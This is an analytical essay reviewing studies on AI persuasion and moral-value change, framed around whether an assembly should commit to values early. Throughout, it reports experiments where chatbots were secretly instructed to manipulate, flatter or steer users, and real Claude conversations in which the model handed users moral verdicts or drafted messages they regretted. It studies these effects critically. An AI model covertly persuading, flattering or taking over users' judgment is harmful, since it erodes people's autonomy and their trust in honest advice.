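In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes suggested that AI could have a large effect on opinions without any superhuman skill. Human persuaders have little time for each person, she argued, while friends and partners have a great deal and probably influence people more. An AI could have as much time as a partner does. She defined three capabilities, and each would count as achieved if it worked on about half of people:

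- **Highly competent persuasion.** Someone hears in advance that she will talk to an AI that may lie to her and show her fake videos. She talks to it for as long as she likes, and for the next few days she trusts it above her other sources.
- **A companion bot.** After some months with an AI persona made for her, she has an emotional bond with it. It affects her opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it can choose the opinions.
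- **An assistant bot.** An AI is so reliable on everyday matters that she also prefers its advice to her friends' on questions where she can't check the answer. She lets it filter her news and becomes tied to the product.

Barnes estimated the chance that each capability would become possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans, given about $100 million of effort beyond general progress. She put it at 15 per cent for highly competent persuasion and 30 per cent for each of the bots, and called these "very made-up numbers". Experiments on persuasion alone can show how much of each capability exists, but they can't show whether she was right, because her estimates also depend on when AI can carry out long-term plans.

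The evidence for highly competent persuasion by AI is thin. Chatbots have changed how some people say they will vote, but that is far from getting people to trust one AI above every other source. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), researchers told participants in three countries beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. A chatbot still moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. About one in 25 people in the United States and one in ten in the other two countries changed their stated vote.

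Barnes argued that an AI wouldn't need to persuade anyone permanently, as long as people came back for more advice before the effect wore off. If she is right, the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured is less reassuring when people use the same AI every day.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people come to want such an AI. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and made it warmer or colder by adjusting the model's internal activity. People with a warm version were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more inclined to look for AI companionship in future, by nearly 6 points. At first they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session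 the difference had fallen to 4 points.

Over the month, people with a warm version also became about 5 points more likely to believe that AI systems are really conscious. Nobody had told the model to argue for this, although the warm versions did talk as if they had feelings. The change is small, but it is the kind Barnes expected, since repeated contact produced it and a single conversation didn't. In a more dramatic case, one person interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, gave up their religion, but we can't tell from one interview how often this happens or how much the AI had to do with it.

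People also seem to warm to AI advisers as they use them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI on five consecutive days. Some of the AIs knew personal details about their users, but repeated use had more effect on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation, though they made that choice straight afterwards. These are early steps towards an assistant that people prefer to their friends, but the studies don't show that users adopt the assistant's opinions.

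The most direct test of whether a chatbot can quietly change people's opinions over time found little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the changes were 1 and 21 percentage points.

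This is a serious problem for the idea that influence simply builds up with use. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for the general public, since someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails gives it few chances to argue about economic policy.

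The assembly is less well protected. Its members take moral advice from AI, so the subject comes up all the time, and they start the conversations themselves. They also do this for ten years instead of eight weeks. Barnes's companion would combine the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured with the hidden argument that Kalla measured separately. The combination might be much stronger than either alone, or people might lose interest in a companion that keeps bringing up politics.

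### Is there a last date for deciding?

The timing premise is about an order of events. Let *c* be the number of years it would take to agree on an early commitment. Let *p* be the number of years until AI can compromise the judgment of enough members to change the result. Let *r* be the number of years humanity would need to settle its values by reflection. Early commitment makes sense only if

*c* < *p* < *r*.

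If *p* is larger than *r*, there is no reason to hurry. If *p* is smaller than *c*, the commitment comes too late, and people with compromised judgment help write it.

Dai estimates that *r* is at least a hundred years, so *p* is probably smaller than *r*. But the argument could also fail because *c* might be large. The United Nations drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in about two years and adopted it in 1948 with eight abstentions, but the declaration wasn't legally binding. The two treaties that made most of it binding came into force only in 1976, and some large countries still haven't joined both. A commitment on the values of powerful AI would have to be harder to undo than either treaty, so two years seems optimistic for *c*, and thirty years is easy to imagine.

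The experiments suggest that judgment is more likely to decline gradually than to fail on a particular date. The effects are a few points in size, differ between people, depend on how often people talk to AI, and fade. Barnes also expected AI companions and assistants to take several years to spread. If the decline is gradual, each further year of waiting would weaken the members' judgment without destroying it, which makes voting this year less urgent. The members could even recover some of their judgment by not consulting AI for a year before the vote, since most of the effect on policy opinions disappears within ten months. This would help only if changes in values fade in the same way and the members keep to the rule.

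But a vote can turn a gradual decline into a sudden change. In the assembly that divided 110 to 90, ten members of the majority could switch sides without reversing the decision, but an eleventh would reverse it. So there may be a last date, though nobody would recognise it at the time.

A hazard rate is a simple way to handle a date that nobody can see. It is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If that chance is *h* every year, the probability that AI compromises the assembly after *c* years but before *r* years is

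(1 − *h*)^*c* − (1 − *h*)^*r*.

With *r* at a hundred years, the results for a quick and a slow agreement are as follows.

| Yearly chance (*h*) | Agreement takes 2 years | Agreement takes 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 90% | 21% |
| 20% | 64% | 0.1% |

The yearly chances are only illustrations, and the real chance would probably rise as AI improves and more people rely on it. The table shows that faster progress in persuasion doesn't always strengthen the case for early commitment. If agreement is quick, raising the yearly chance from 1 to 5 per cent strengthens the case, because the danger is more likely to come before reflection is complete. Raising it from 5 to 20 per cent weakens the case, because even two years may then be too long. If agreement takes thirty years, every increase weakens the case. Someone who thinks AI will soon be able to change values on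 a large scale therefore needs to show that humanity can agree very quickly, or else look for a protection that doesn't require agreement.

Nobody has measured *h*. AI has been more persuasive than debaters and canvassers, but this is weak evidence about *h* because those results concern opinions on policy, and *h* depends on whether an AI that can talk people out of an opinion can also talk them out of a value.

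## Can AI change moral values as well as opinions?

Conversations with AI can change the answers people give to moral questions, and in two experiments from 2026 the answers were still different two weeks later. But the evidence that AI changes values is much weaker than the evidence that it changes policy opinions. A lot depends on what the researchers asked, because a person can change her answer to a moral question without changing the standard she used to answer it.

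### Verdicts, inclinations and rankings

A member of the assembly hears that a manager promoted his niece although she does her job badly, and thinks this was very wrong. Researchers measure verdicts like this by describing a case and asking people to rate it, for instance from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). If the member gives a milder rating next month, she may care less about fairness than she did, or she may care as much as before but have heard that the niece was about to lose her home.

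A general moral inclination is a tendency that appears across a person's judgments of many cases. People with a utilitarian inclination favour whatever has the best results overall. People with a deontological inclination favour following moral rules, such as the rule against harming innocent people, even when breaking a rule would do more good. A single dilemma can't separate the two inclinations, because someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may feel strongly about the rule or may not care much about the five.

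Process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, gets around this with two sets of dilemmas. In one set, a harmful act would have the best overall result, so the inclinations conflict. In the other, a similar act would do too little good to justify the harm, so both inclinations lead people to reject it. Suppose that concern for results settles a person's answer with probability *U*, and that when it doesn't, the rule against harm settles it with probability *D*. She will then reject the harmful act in a share *A* = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* of the dilemmas where the inclinations agree, and in a share *C* = (1 − *U*)*D* of those where they conflict. It follows that

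*U* = *A* − *C* and *D* = *C* / (1 − *U*).

A member who rejects harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the inclinations agree, and in six of the ten where they conflict, has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86. If she later rejects harm in only three of the ten conflicting dilemmas and her other answers stay the same, *U* doubles to 0.6 while *D* falls only to 0.75. Most of the change comes from her caring more about results.

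A person's ranking of values is what matters more to her when two things she cares about conflict. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used questionnaire to measure it. The respondent reads 57 short portraits of people who care about different things and rates how much each one is like her, from 1 to 6. Researchers subtract her average rating from her scores to see how much she values success, for example, relative to everything else. They can then compare her personal focus (success, power, independence and new experience) with her social focus (security, tradition and concern for others).

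Values are general standards, so inclinations and rankings are closer to them than verdicts are. Even so, a changed questionnaire score doesn't always mean a person's values have changed. Psychologists distinguish a person's lasting ranking of values, which usually shifts slowly over years, from her momentary priorities. A questionnaire given right after a conversation may measure only these priorities, so it matters whether researchers ask again later.

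### Verdicts on cases that people were unsure about

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* measured verdicts on particular cases, although its title refers to values. The participants, young adults in Hong Kong, each rated eight cases, such as a judge hearing a friend's case and a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler. They discussed four of the cases with a chatbot for five minutes each. For the other four, they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each case again straight afterwards, and 47 of the 53 participants rated the cases again about two weeks later.

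The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. To lower a rating, it asked about matters such as the pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to put things right. To raise one, it brought up foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and were at 6.8 two weeks later. The 26 participants in the analysis who had also given low ratings raised them from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four cases barely changed on average.

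Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Participants had 13 seconds to give each rating, and someone who hurriedly picks an 8 might pick a 7 on another day. Ratings that are extreme the first time tend to be less extreme the next time, even if nobody has changed their mind. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so this drift would look like successful persuasion. The steady average for the other four cases doesn't rule out such drift, because high ratings that drift down and low ratings that drift up cancel out.

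The researchers checked for this by splitting the ratings from the unrelated-chat cases into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot had targeted did. Regression therefore probably doesn't explain the immediate effect, although the difference for the lenient direction was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

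The later ratings are harder to interpret. Over the following two weeks, ratings that had started above 5 fell among participants who had an unrelated chat, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about where they were. The researchers concluded that the persuasion had lasted. But the same results could also mean that the unrelated-chat ratings were catching up, and that many participants would have given milder ratings after two weeks anyway. Comparing the total change from first rating to last in the two groups would help decide between these readings, but the researchers didn't report it for the split ratings.

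The reported overall persuasion score was still higher for the discussed cases than for the unrelated-chat cases after two weeks (*p* = 0.043). But for the unrelated-chat cases, this score counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so drift from the two ends of the scale could again cancel out. The experiment is decent evidence that a chatbot can change verdicts immediately, but weak evidence that the change lasts.

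Another gap is that nobody in the experiment had a neutral discussion of a moral case. Someone who thinks about a case for five minutes may see more sides of it and move towards the middle without anyone steering her.

People's views on these cases were also probably easy to move. The researchers picked the cases partly because people in a pilot study had rated them near the middle of the scale, with an average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. A member who is unsure about the judge may be completely sure that torture is wrong. The changes were also mostly limited to the question the chatbot was steering. Participants' ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed only slightly and inconsistently, and the overall effect had disappeared after two weeks. The researchers noted that they had told the chatbot to target judgments of immorality, which are separate from judgments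 about punishment.

### An inclination that carries over to politics

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied people's moral inclinations. They made two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from deontological principles and one that reasoned from utilitarian principles. In their first study, 124 people worked alone to answer the 20 dilemmas of the process dissociation method. A week later, each participant discussed every dilemma with one of the two models before answering it again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. Scores are standardised, so one unit is roughly the typical spread between people.

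| Model and inclination | Before | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological model: deontological inclination | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological model: utilitarian inclination | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian model: deontological inclination | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian model: utilitarian inclination | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The researchers compared the groups using *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both large differences. Two weeks later they differed by 0.53 and 0.73, which is still a lot for one session with a chatbot. The deontological gap had shrunk by about two fifths and the utilitarian gap by a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay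 slight.

The researchers in this study assigned people to the models at random, so the models must have caused the difference between the groups. But no group answered the dilemmas without a model, so the study can't show how much either model changed people's answers. Answering the same dilemmas three times might change people's answers too.

A second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that answered alone. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological model had a stronger deontological inclination (*d* = 0.77) and a weaker utilitarian one (*d* = −0.75). The utilitarian model strengthened the utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.67) but had no clear effect on the deontological one. Both models therefore shifted people's moral inclinations, at least during the session.

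At the follow-up in the first study, participants answered the same dilemmas they had discussed. They might have remembered 20 conclusions without changing their general outlook, and process dissociation would have given much the same scores either way. The second study provides some evidence against this. After the dilemmas, participants gave their views on 11 policies that the models had not been set up to discuss, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists.

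Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological model, by strengthening people's deontological inclination, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and lowered their agreement with ten of them. Most of the drops were between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Support fell both for policies the American left favours and for those the right favours. The researchers argue that someone who mainly wants to avoid doing wrong sees more risk in approving a new policy than in leaving things alone. The utilitarian model had no clear effect of this kind, perhaps because people who judge policies by their results can still disagree about what those results will be.

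These estimates multiply a model's effect on the inclination by the link between the inclination and support for a policy. The researchers assigned the models at random but couldn't assign the inclinations, so something else about these people may explain the link. If the link is causal, changing an inclination could do much more than changing an opinion. Strengthening a member's inclination to avoid wrongdoing could affect how she votes on everything, not just on a single issue such as vaccination. It might even make her reluctant to approve an early commitment, whatever values it contained.

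The models may not have compromised anyone's judgment. Philosophy students also spend hours with people who argue for one moral theory, and many are glad of it. But the groups began with almost the same inclinations, and each person was randomly assigned a model. This should be uncomfortable for anyone who thinks the right values are the ones people would hold after reflection. If the discussions counted as reflection, the result depended on who had programmed the model.

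### When nobody tells the AI which way to push

In both of these experiments, the AI was set up to favor a particular view. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested AI without that instruction in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes where they live now. Before writing about one of the dilemmas, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The other 50 participants instead read a fixed AI-written summary of considerations already in the dilemma.

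Participants filled in a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire after each of three dilemmas, and only the second dilemma involved AI. Compared with people who only read the summary, those who had talked to a model moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51), mostly by giving more weight to achievement and power. The conversations seem to have made success more important to them, but they rated concern for others about as highly as before.

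After the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. The typical session lasted less than half an hour, so the effect had nearly disappeared within minutes. The study was too small to rule out a slight remaining effect, but there was no sign of a large one.

The cause of the shift is unclear. The people who talked to a model spent nearly four minutes longer on that part of the session than the people who read the summary, and they had to participate more actively, so the extra thinking could account for some of the shift. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models reflect the outlook of rich Western societies, which put more weight on personal achievement, but they didn't test that explanation.

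Models from three competing companies all moved people in the same direction. If undirected influence were random, its effects on different users would cancel out, and a population's values would stay about the same. Wei Dai's worry about accidental corruption is more serious if the models share a bias, because using several of them wouldn't protect anyone. However, the advice people wrote contained words and ideas from their own conversations, and it was about as varied as the advice of people who had only read the summary.

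Even a shift this brief would matter if the assembly's members voted right after talking to an AI. They might give slightly too much weight to personal success when deciding what they owe distant generations. If the shift fades as quickly as it did here, a break before the vote would probably be enough, and much easier than a year without AI.

These experiments can't establish that directed influence lasts and undirected influence fades, because they tested people differently. Lyu and colleagues had people discuss 20 dilemmas and then tested them on the same 20. Rahman and colleagues gave people one short conversation and then tested them on a new dilemma and new questions, which is a harder test. Older research does suggest that deliberate attempts can have longer-lasting effects on how people rank their values. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's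 value priorities, mostly with small to medium effects. They also cite a half-hour exercise whose effects researchers could still detect after four weeks. An AI could presumably lead people through the same exercise.

### Potential and actual distortion in ordinary use

Participants in experiments discuss moral dilemmas because researchers pay them to. To see what people do on their own initiative, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions.

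In their terms, a value judgment is distorted if it doesn't fit the person's own values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would destroy a forest. If an AI tells her that the forest is only scrubland, it distorts her beliefs. If it presses her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above the environment, it distorts her value judgment. If she asks it to write a public comment and the comment doesn't express her view, it distorts her action.

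Transcripts seldom show a person's underlying values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her illness. The doctor could easily lead her to act against her own interests, even though most doctors don't. A conversation has the potential to distort a user's value judgments when she lets the AI make them for her, for example by asking it whether she is a good person or saying she trusts only its ethical guidance.

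The classifiers flagged severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 with severe potential to distort someone's value judgments. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent).

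Users who handed over their moral judgments nearly always asked for a verdict, typically on a partner, a relative or their own behaviour. Claude often gave one, calling someone "toxic" or telling the user to leave, and users rarely objected. The assembly's members would be in a similar position if they asked their advisers what to think about animals and accepted the answer.

Actual distortion is harder to find. The classifiers detected signs of it in users' beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, in their actions in 0.018 per cent, and in their value judgments in none. Sharma and colleagues warn that some value judgments may still have been distorted, because their method depends on what users say in the same conversation. Someone who later regrets following a chatbot's moral verdict may never return to say so.

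The regret the researchers did find was about actions. Some users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them on, and then wished they hadn't. The researchers report the phrase "it wasn't me". This is evidence that AI led people to act against their values, but also that those values hadn't changed, since the users judged the messages by them afterwards. A user whose values had changed would probably have been pleased with the message, so a search for regret would have missed her.

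People also seem to like conversations in which they give up some of their judgment. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Conversations with signs of actual distortion in actions or value judgments were rated well below average, probably because those signs often included regret. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and because they rated whole conversations, the ratings don't show that they liked the distortion itself.

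Companies that train AI on approval could end up encouraging it to take over users' judgment. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and that developers use in training. On 360 artificial prompts, picking the replies it scored highest neither noticeably increased nor reduced how often Claude took over the user's judgment. Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

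### From changed answers to a changed population

Whether small shifts matter for a whole population depends heavily on how much of each one survives until the next conversation. Suppose that every session moves a person by *s*, and that a fraction *k* of her total shift remains when the next session begins. If the shifts simply add up, her total shift just after a session approaches

*s* / (1 − *k*).

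In the first study by Lyu and colleagues, about 59 per cent of the gap in deontological inclination and 74 per cent of the gap in utilitarian inclination remained after two weeks. With a session every two weeks, the total shift would approach 2.4 times the first shift for deontological inclination and 3.9 times for utilitarian inclination. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, almost nothing remained, so even daily conversations would not add up to more than the first shift.

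Real people's values would probably shift much less than the larger totals, because hearing an argument again has little effect on someone who already accepts it. Eight weeks of hidden argument about economic policy also had very little effect in Kalla's experiment. And in this model, the changes in values last only as long as people keep talking to the AI.

The effect on a population also depends on whether different models influence people in the same direction. If half the public talked to a deontological model and half to a utilitarian one, average moral inclinations might hardly change, though people would end up further apart. A lasting change in the whole population's values would require one very popular model or several models with the same bias. Rahman and colleagues found a shared direction, which makes the second possibility worth taking seriously, but the effect they found faded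 almost at once.

The best evidence of a real change in values would come from people who had stopped using the AI months earlier and who answered differently on questions they had never discussed with it. Lyu and colleagues come closest, with a two-week delay in one study and new questions in the other, but neither study had both.

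## Can people tell when AI has shifted their judgment?

People often can't tell, at least when the influence is subtle. In several experiments from 2026, most people didn't notice that an AI was steering them, and general warnings did little to protect them. The researchers detected the shift by comparing people who had used the slanted AI with people who hadn't.

The case for early commitment relies on the premise that people will not notice when AI has shifted their judgment (4). Even if this is true of every member of the assembly, someone else might notice and tell them in time, so the premise may not give the assembly a reason to vote this year.

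Take a member who has discussed animals with an AI adviser for a year. To protect her judgment without help, she would have to do four things:

- notice that the adviser is slanted
- notice that her own view has moved
- attribute the movement to the adviser
- correct for it

A person advised by an AI may manage some of the steps in recognising and correcting its influence but not others. She may know that the adviser is slanted but believe that it hasn't affected her. She may know that she cares less about animals than she used to, but attribute the change to a book. Or she may realise that the adviser changed her mind and see no reason to change it back. Most experiments test only one or two of these steps, so a finding that "people don't notice" can mean quite different things.

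### Noticing that the AI is slanted

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. The researchers gave people a writing program that suggested slanted ways to continue their sentences. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

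In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with unrelated ones to hide the purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone.

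In the other experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI moved towards the side it favoured, while the opinions of people who wrote without it did not change.

Most of the people who saw slanted suggestions said the assistant was reasonable and balanced. They said this after writing, when many had already moved towards the assistant's position. People tend to find a view balanced when they share it, so the shift itself may have helped to hide the slant. In the same way, the assembly member might find her adviser fairer after a year than she did at the start, even if the adviser hadn't changed.

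People can also fail to notice when AI is biased in their favour. Sycophantic AI flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that participants in a study published in *Science* in March 2026 often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models only echoed what the participants already thought.

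*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) let people report manipulation while it was happening. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points, the chatbot followed an instruction to manipulate them. For example, it might describe one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings, or it might claim to remember the smell of bread.

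Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80 per cent flagged none of the manipulative ones. Even in groups that had read definitions of the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, the typical participant flagged nothing. These results may overstate how often people missed the manipulation, because flagging takes effort. Someone busy choosing a hotel may notice that a compliment is manipulative and carry on without reporting it.

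People do notice clumsy manipulation. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, first tested a manipulative chatbot on 12 volunteers, who often recognised the manipulation without help. One felt it was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The researchers then made the chatbot subtler for their main experiment.

That was a sensible choice for testing a warning system, but it means experiments on hidden influence partly measure how well the researchers hid it. They don't show how much of the influence people meet in ordinary use goes unnoticed. Some claims that participants were unaware are also based on thin evidence. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral verdicts, for example, the evidence is that participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the unrelated one about equally.

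### Noticing that one's own view has moved

The most striking evidence on this question comes from a 2012 experiment that did not involve AI. The Swedish researchers Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. They then used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two statements, so that the answers expressed the opposite of what people had meant. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. Many gave coherent arguments for a position they had rejected minutes before.

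Someone who doesn't notice that her written position has been reversed seems unlikely to notice her views drifting over a year. But people who accept a reversed answer may not have had a settled view, so choice blindness may be better evidence about answers people make up on the spot than about the standards they live by. It also shows a danger in relying on records. These people had a record of their views in their own handwriting, but somebody had altered it and they accepted the altered version. A member who let her AI adviser keep her notes could be misled in the same way.

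An honest record makes this step easy. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans with stock market experience ranked three drug companies as investments, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. Throughout the conversation, the screen showed each person's first ranking next to the AI's, so nobody had to remember it. A member's concern for animals doesn't fit on one line as a ranking of three companies does, but she could write down her verdicts on 50 cases this year, give the list to someone she trusts, and judge the same cases again later.

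Experiments on AI influence could test this step directly by asking people what they used to think and comparing their answers with what they said at the time. The experiments here mostly asked whether people felt influenced. A person can answer no because she hasn't noticed any change, or because she has noticed one and thinks she changed her mind on her own.

### Attributing the change to the AI

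People generally see bias in others more easily than in themselves. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called this the bias blind spot in 2002. Their participants rated themselves as less prone to biases than the average American or their fellow travellers at an airport. Some participants who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how the tendency to see oneself as better than average could have affected them.

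Most participants in the autocomplete experiments likewise denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Of those who wrote about testing and saw suggestions, about 30 per cent accepted none of the suggested words. Their opinions shifted too, even though they had good reason to think they had resisted.

Still, the average shift doesn't prove that the majority who denied any influence were wrong. A shift of nearly half a point could mean that almost everyone moved a little, or that nearly half the participants moved a full point and the rest didn't move. In the second case, most of the denials might be correct. To find out, researchers have to compare each person's denial with the change in that person's answers.

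Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *First Impressions*, using AI summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products, such as a camera and a dog leash, after reading each product's description. Participants rated the product again after reading each of two further sources, an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. Half saw the summary first, and half saw the reviews first. The researchers measured each source's influence by how much the rating changed after the participant read it. At the end, participants ranked the sources by how helpful they had been.

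Participants in a study by Wang and colleagues ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but the researchers calculated that the summary had influenced them more than the reviews in 27 to 28 per cent. The researchers conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries affect them. However, they hadn't originally planned this analysis, and how helpful people find a summary isn't quite the same as how much it influences them. A summary had much more effect when people read it first. Someone who formed her opinion from the summary and then found that the reviews confirmed it might reasonably call the reviews more helpful.

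Participants had some sense of which sources had influenced them. The sources they ranked as more helpful tended to have influenced them more, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22 to 0.25, and about as strong for AI summaries as for reviews. Their rankings identified the more influential source in about two thirds of cases, and they might have done about as well by always picking the reviews.

The experiment with drug companies gives the best evidence that people can correctly attribute a change in their judgment to AI. Its AI argued for a ranking of the companies that the researchers had chosen in advance. It used the same facts about the companies with everyone, but for half of the participants it tied its arguments to their work, age, household and values. These participants noticed the tailoring, rating it at 5.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.39 among the others. They also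 said that the AI had influenced them more (5.20 compared with 4.46), and they were right, since 59 per cent of them changed their rankings, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

People with less investing experience also felt more influenced than people with more. Their rankings seem to have moved further too, although that difference could be due to chance. So people can have some idea when an AI has shifted their judgment. They may be better at noticing it just after an open argument with the AI than after it has been finishing their sentences.

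### Correcting for the influence

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias in the suggestions before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither group's views shifted any less than those of participants who were told nothing.

People who learned about the bias afterwards may have reconsidered and kept their new opinions because the arguments seemed good. But in the experiment on testing, people who read the AI's arguments as a list shifted less than people who saw them while writing. Unless they paid less attention to the list, part of the shift came from writing with the tool. Williams-Ceci and colleagues can't say exactly how this works. People may infer what they believe from what they have just written, or adjust their beliefs to match it. Few people would accept either as a good reason to change their minds, so this part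 of the shift comes close to compromised judgment.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings that stayed on the screen. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that the chatbot might agree with people "even when you are wrong", and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

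The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The strongest banner lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand to call a benefit negligible only if the confidence interval ruled out 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for the two explicit banners reached 0.19 and 0.20. The banners may therefore have helped slightly, though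 a large benefit is very unlikely. The experiment can't show what share of the chatbot's influence remained, because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not think a general warning applies to them. They may accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. The banners also left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before, and that feeling may be what shifts their judgment. Earlier research found that flattery can affect people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere.

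In the experiment with drug companies, people felt the AI's influence and followed it anyway. It isn't obvious that they should have resisted, because the researchers had picked companies that an investor could sensibly rank in any order, and someone who changes her ranking because of a good argument may be glad of the influence. But the researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible orders without regard to the merits, and they didn't tell participants this until the end. Carlsmith discusses testing an influence by asking whether it would have worked just as well for any other conclusion. Participants couldn't apply this test because each heard the AI argue for only one order.

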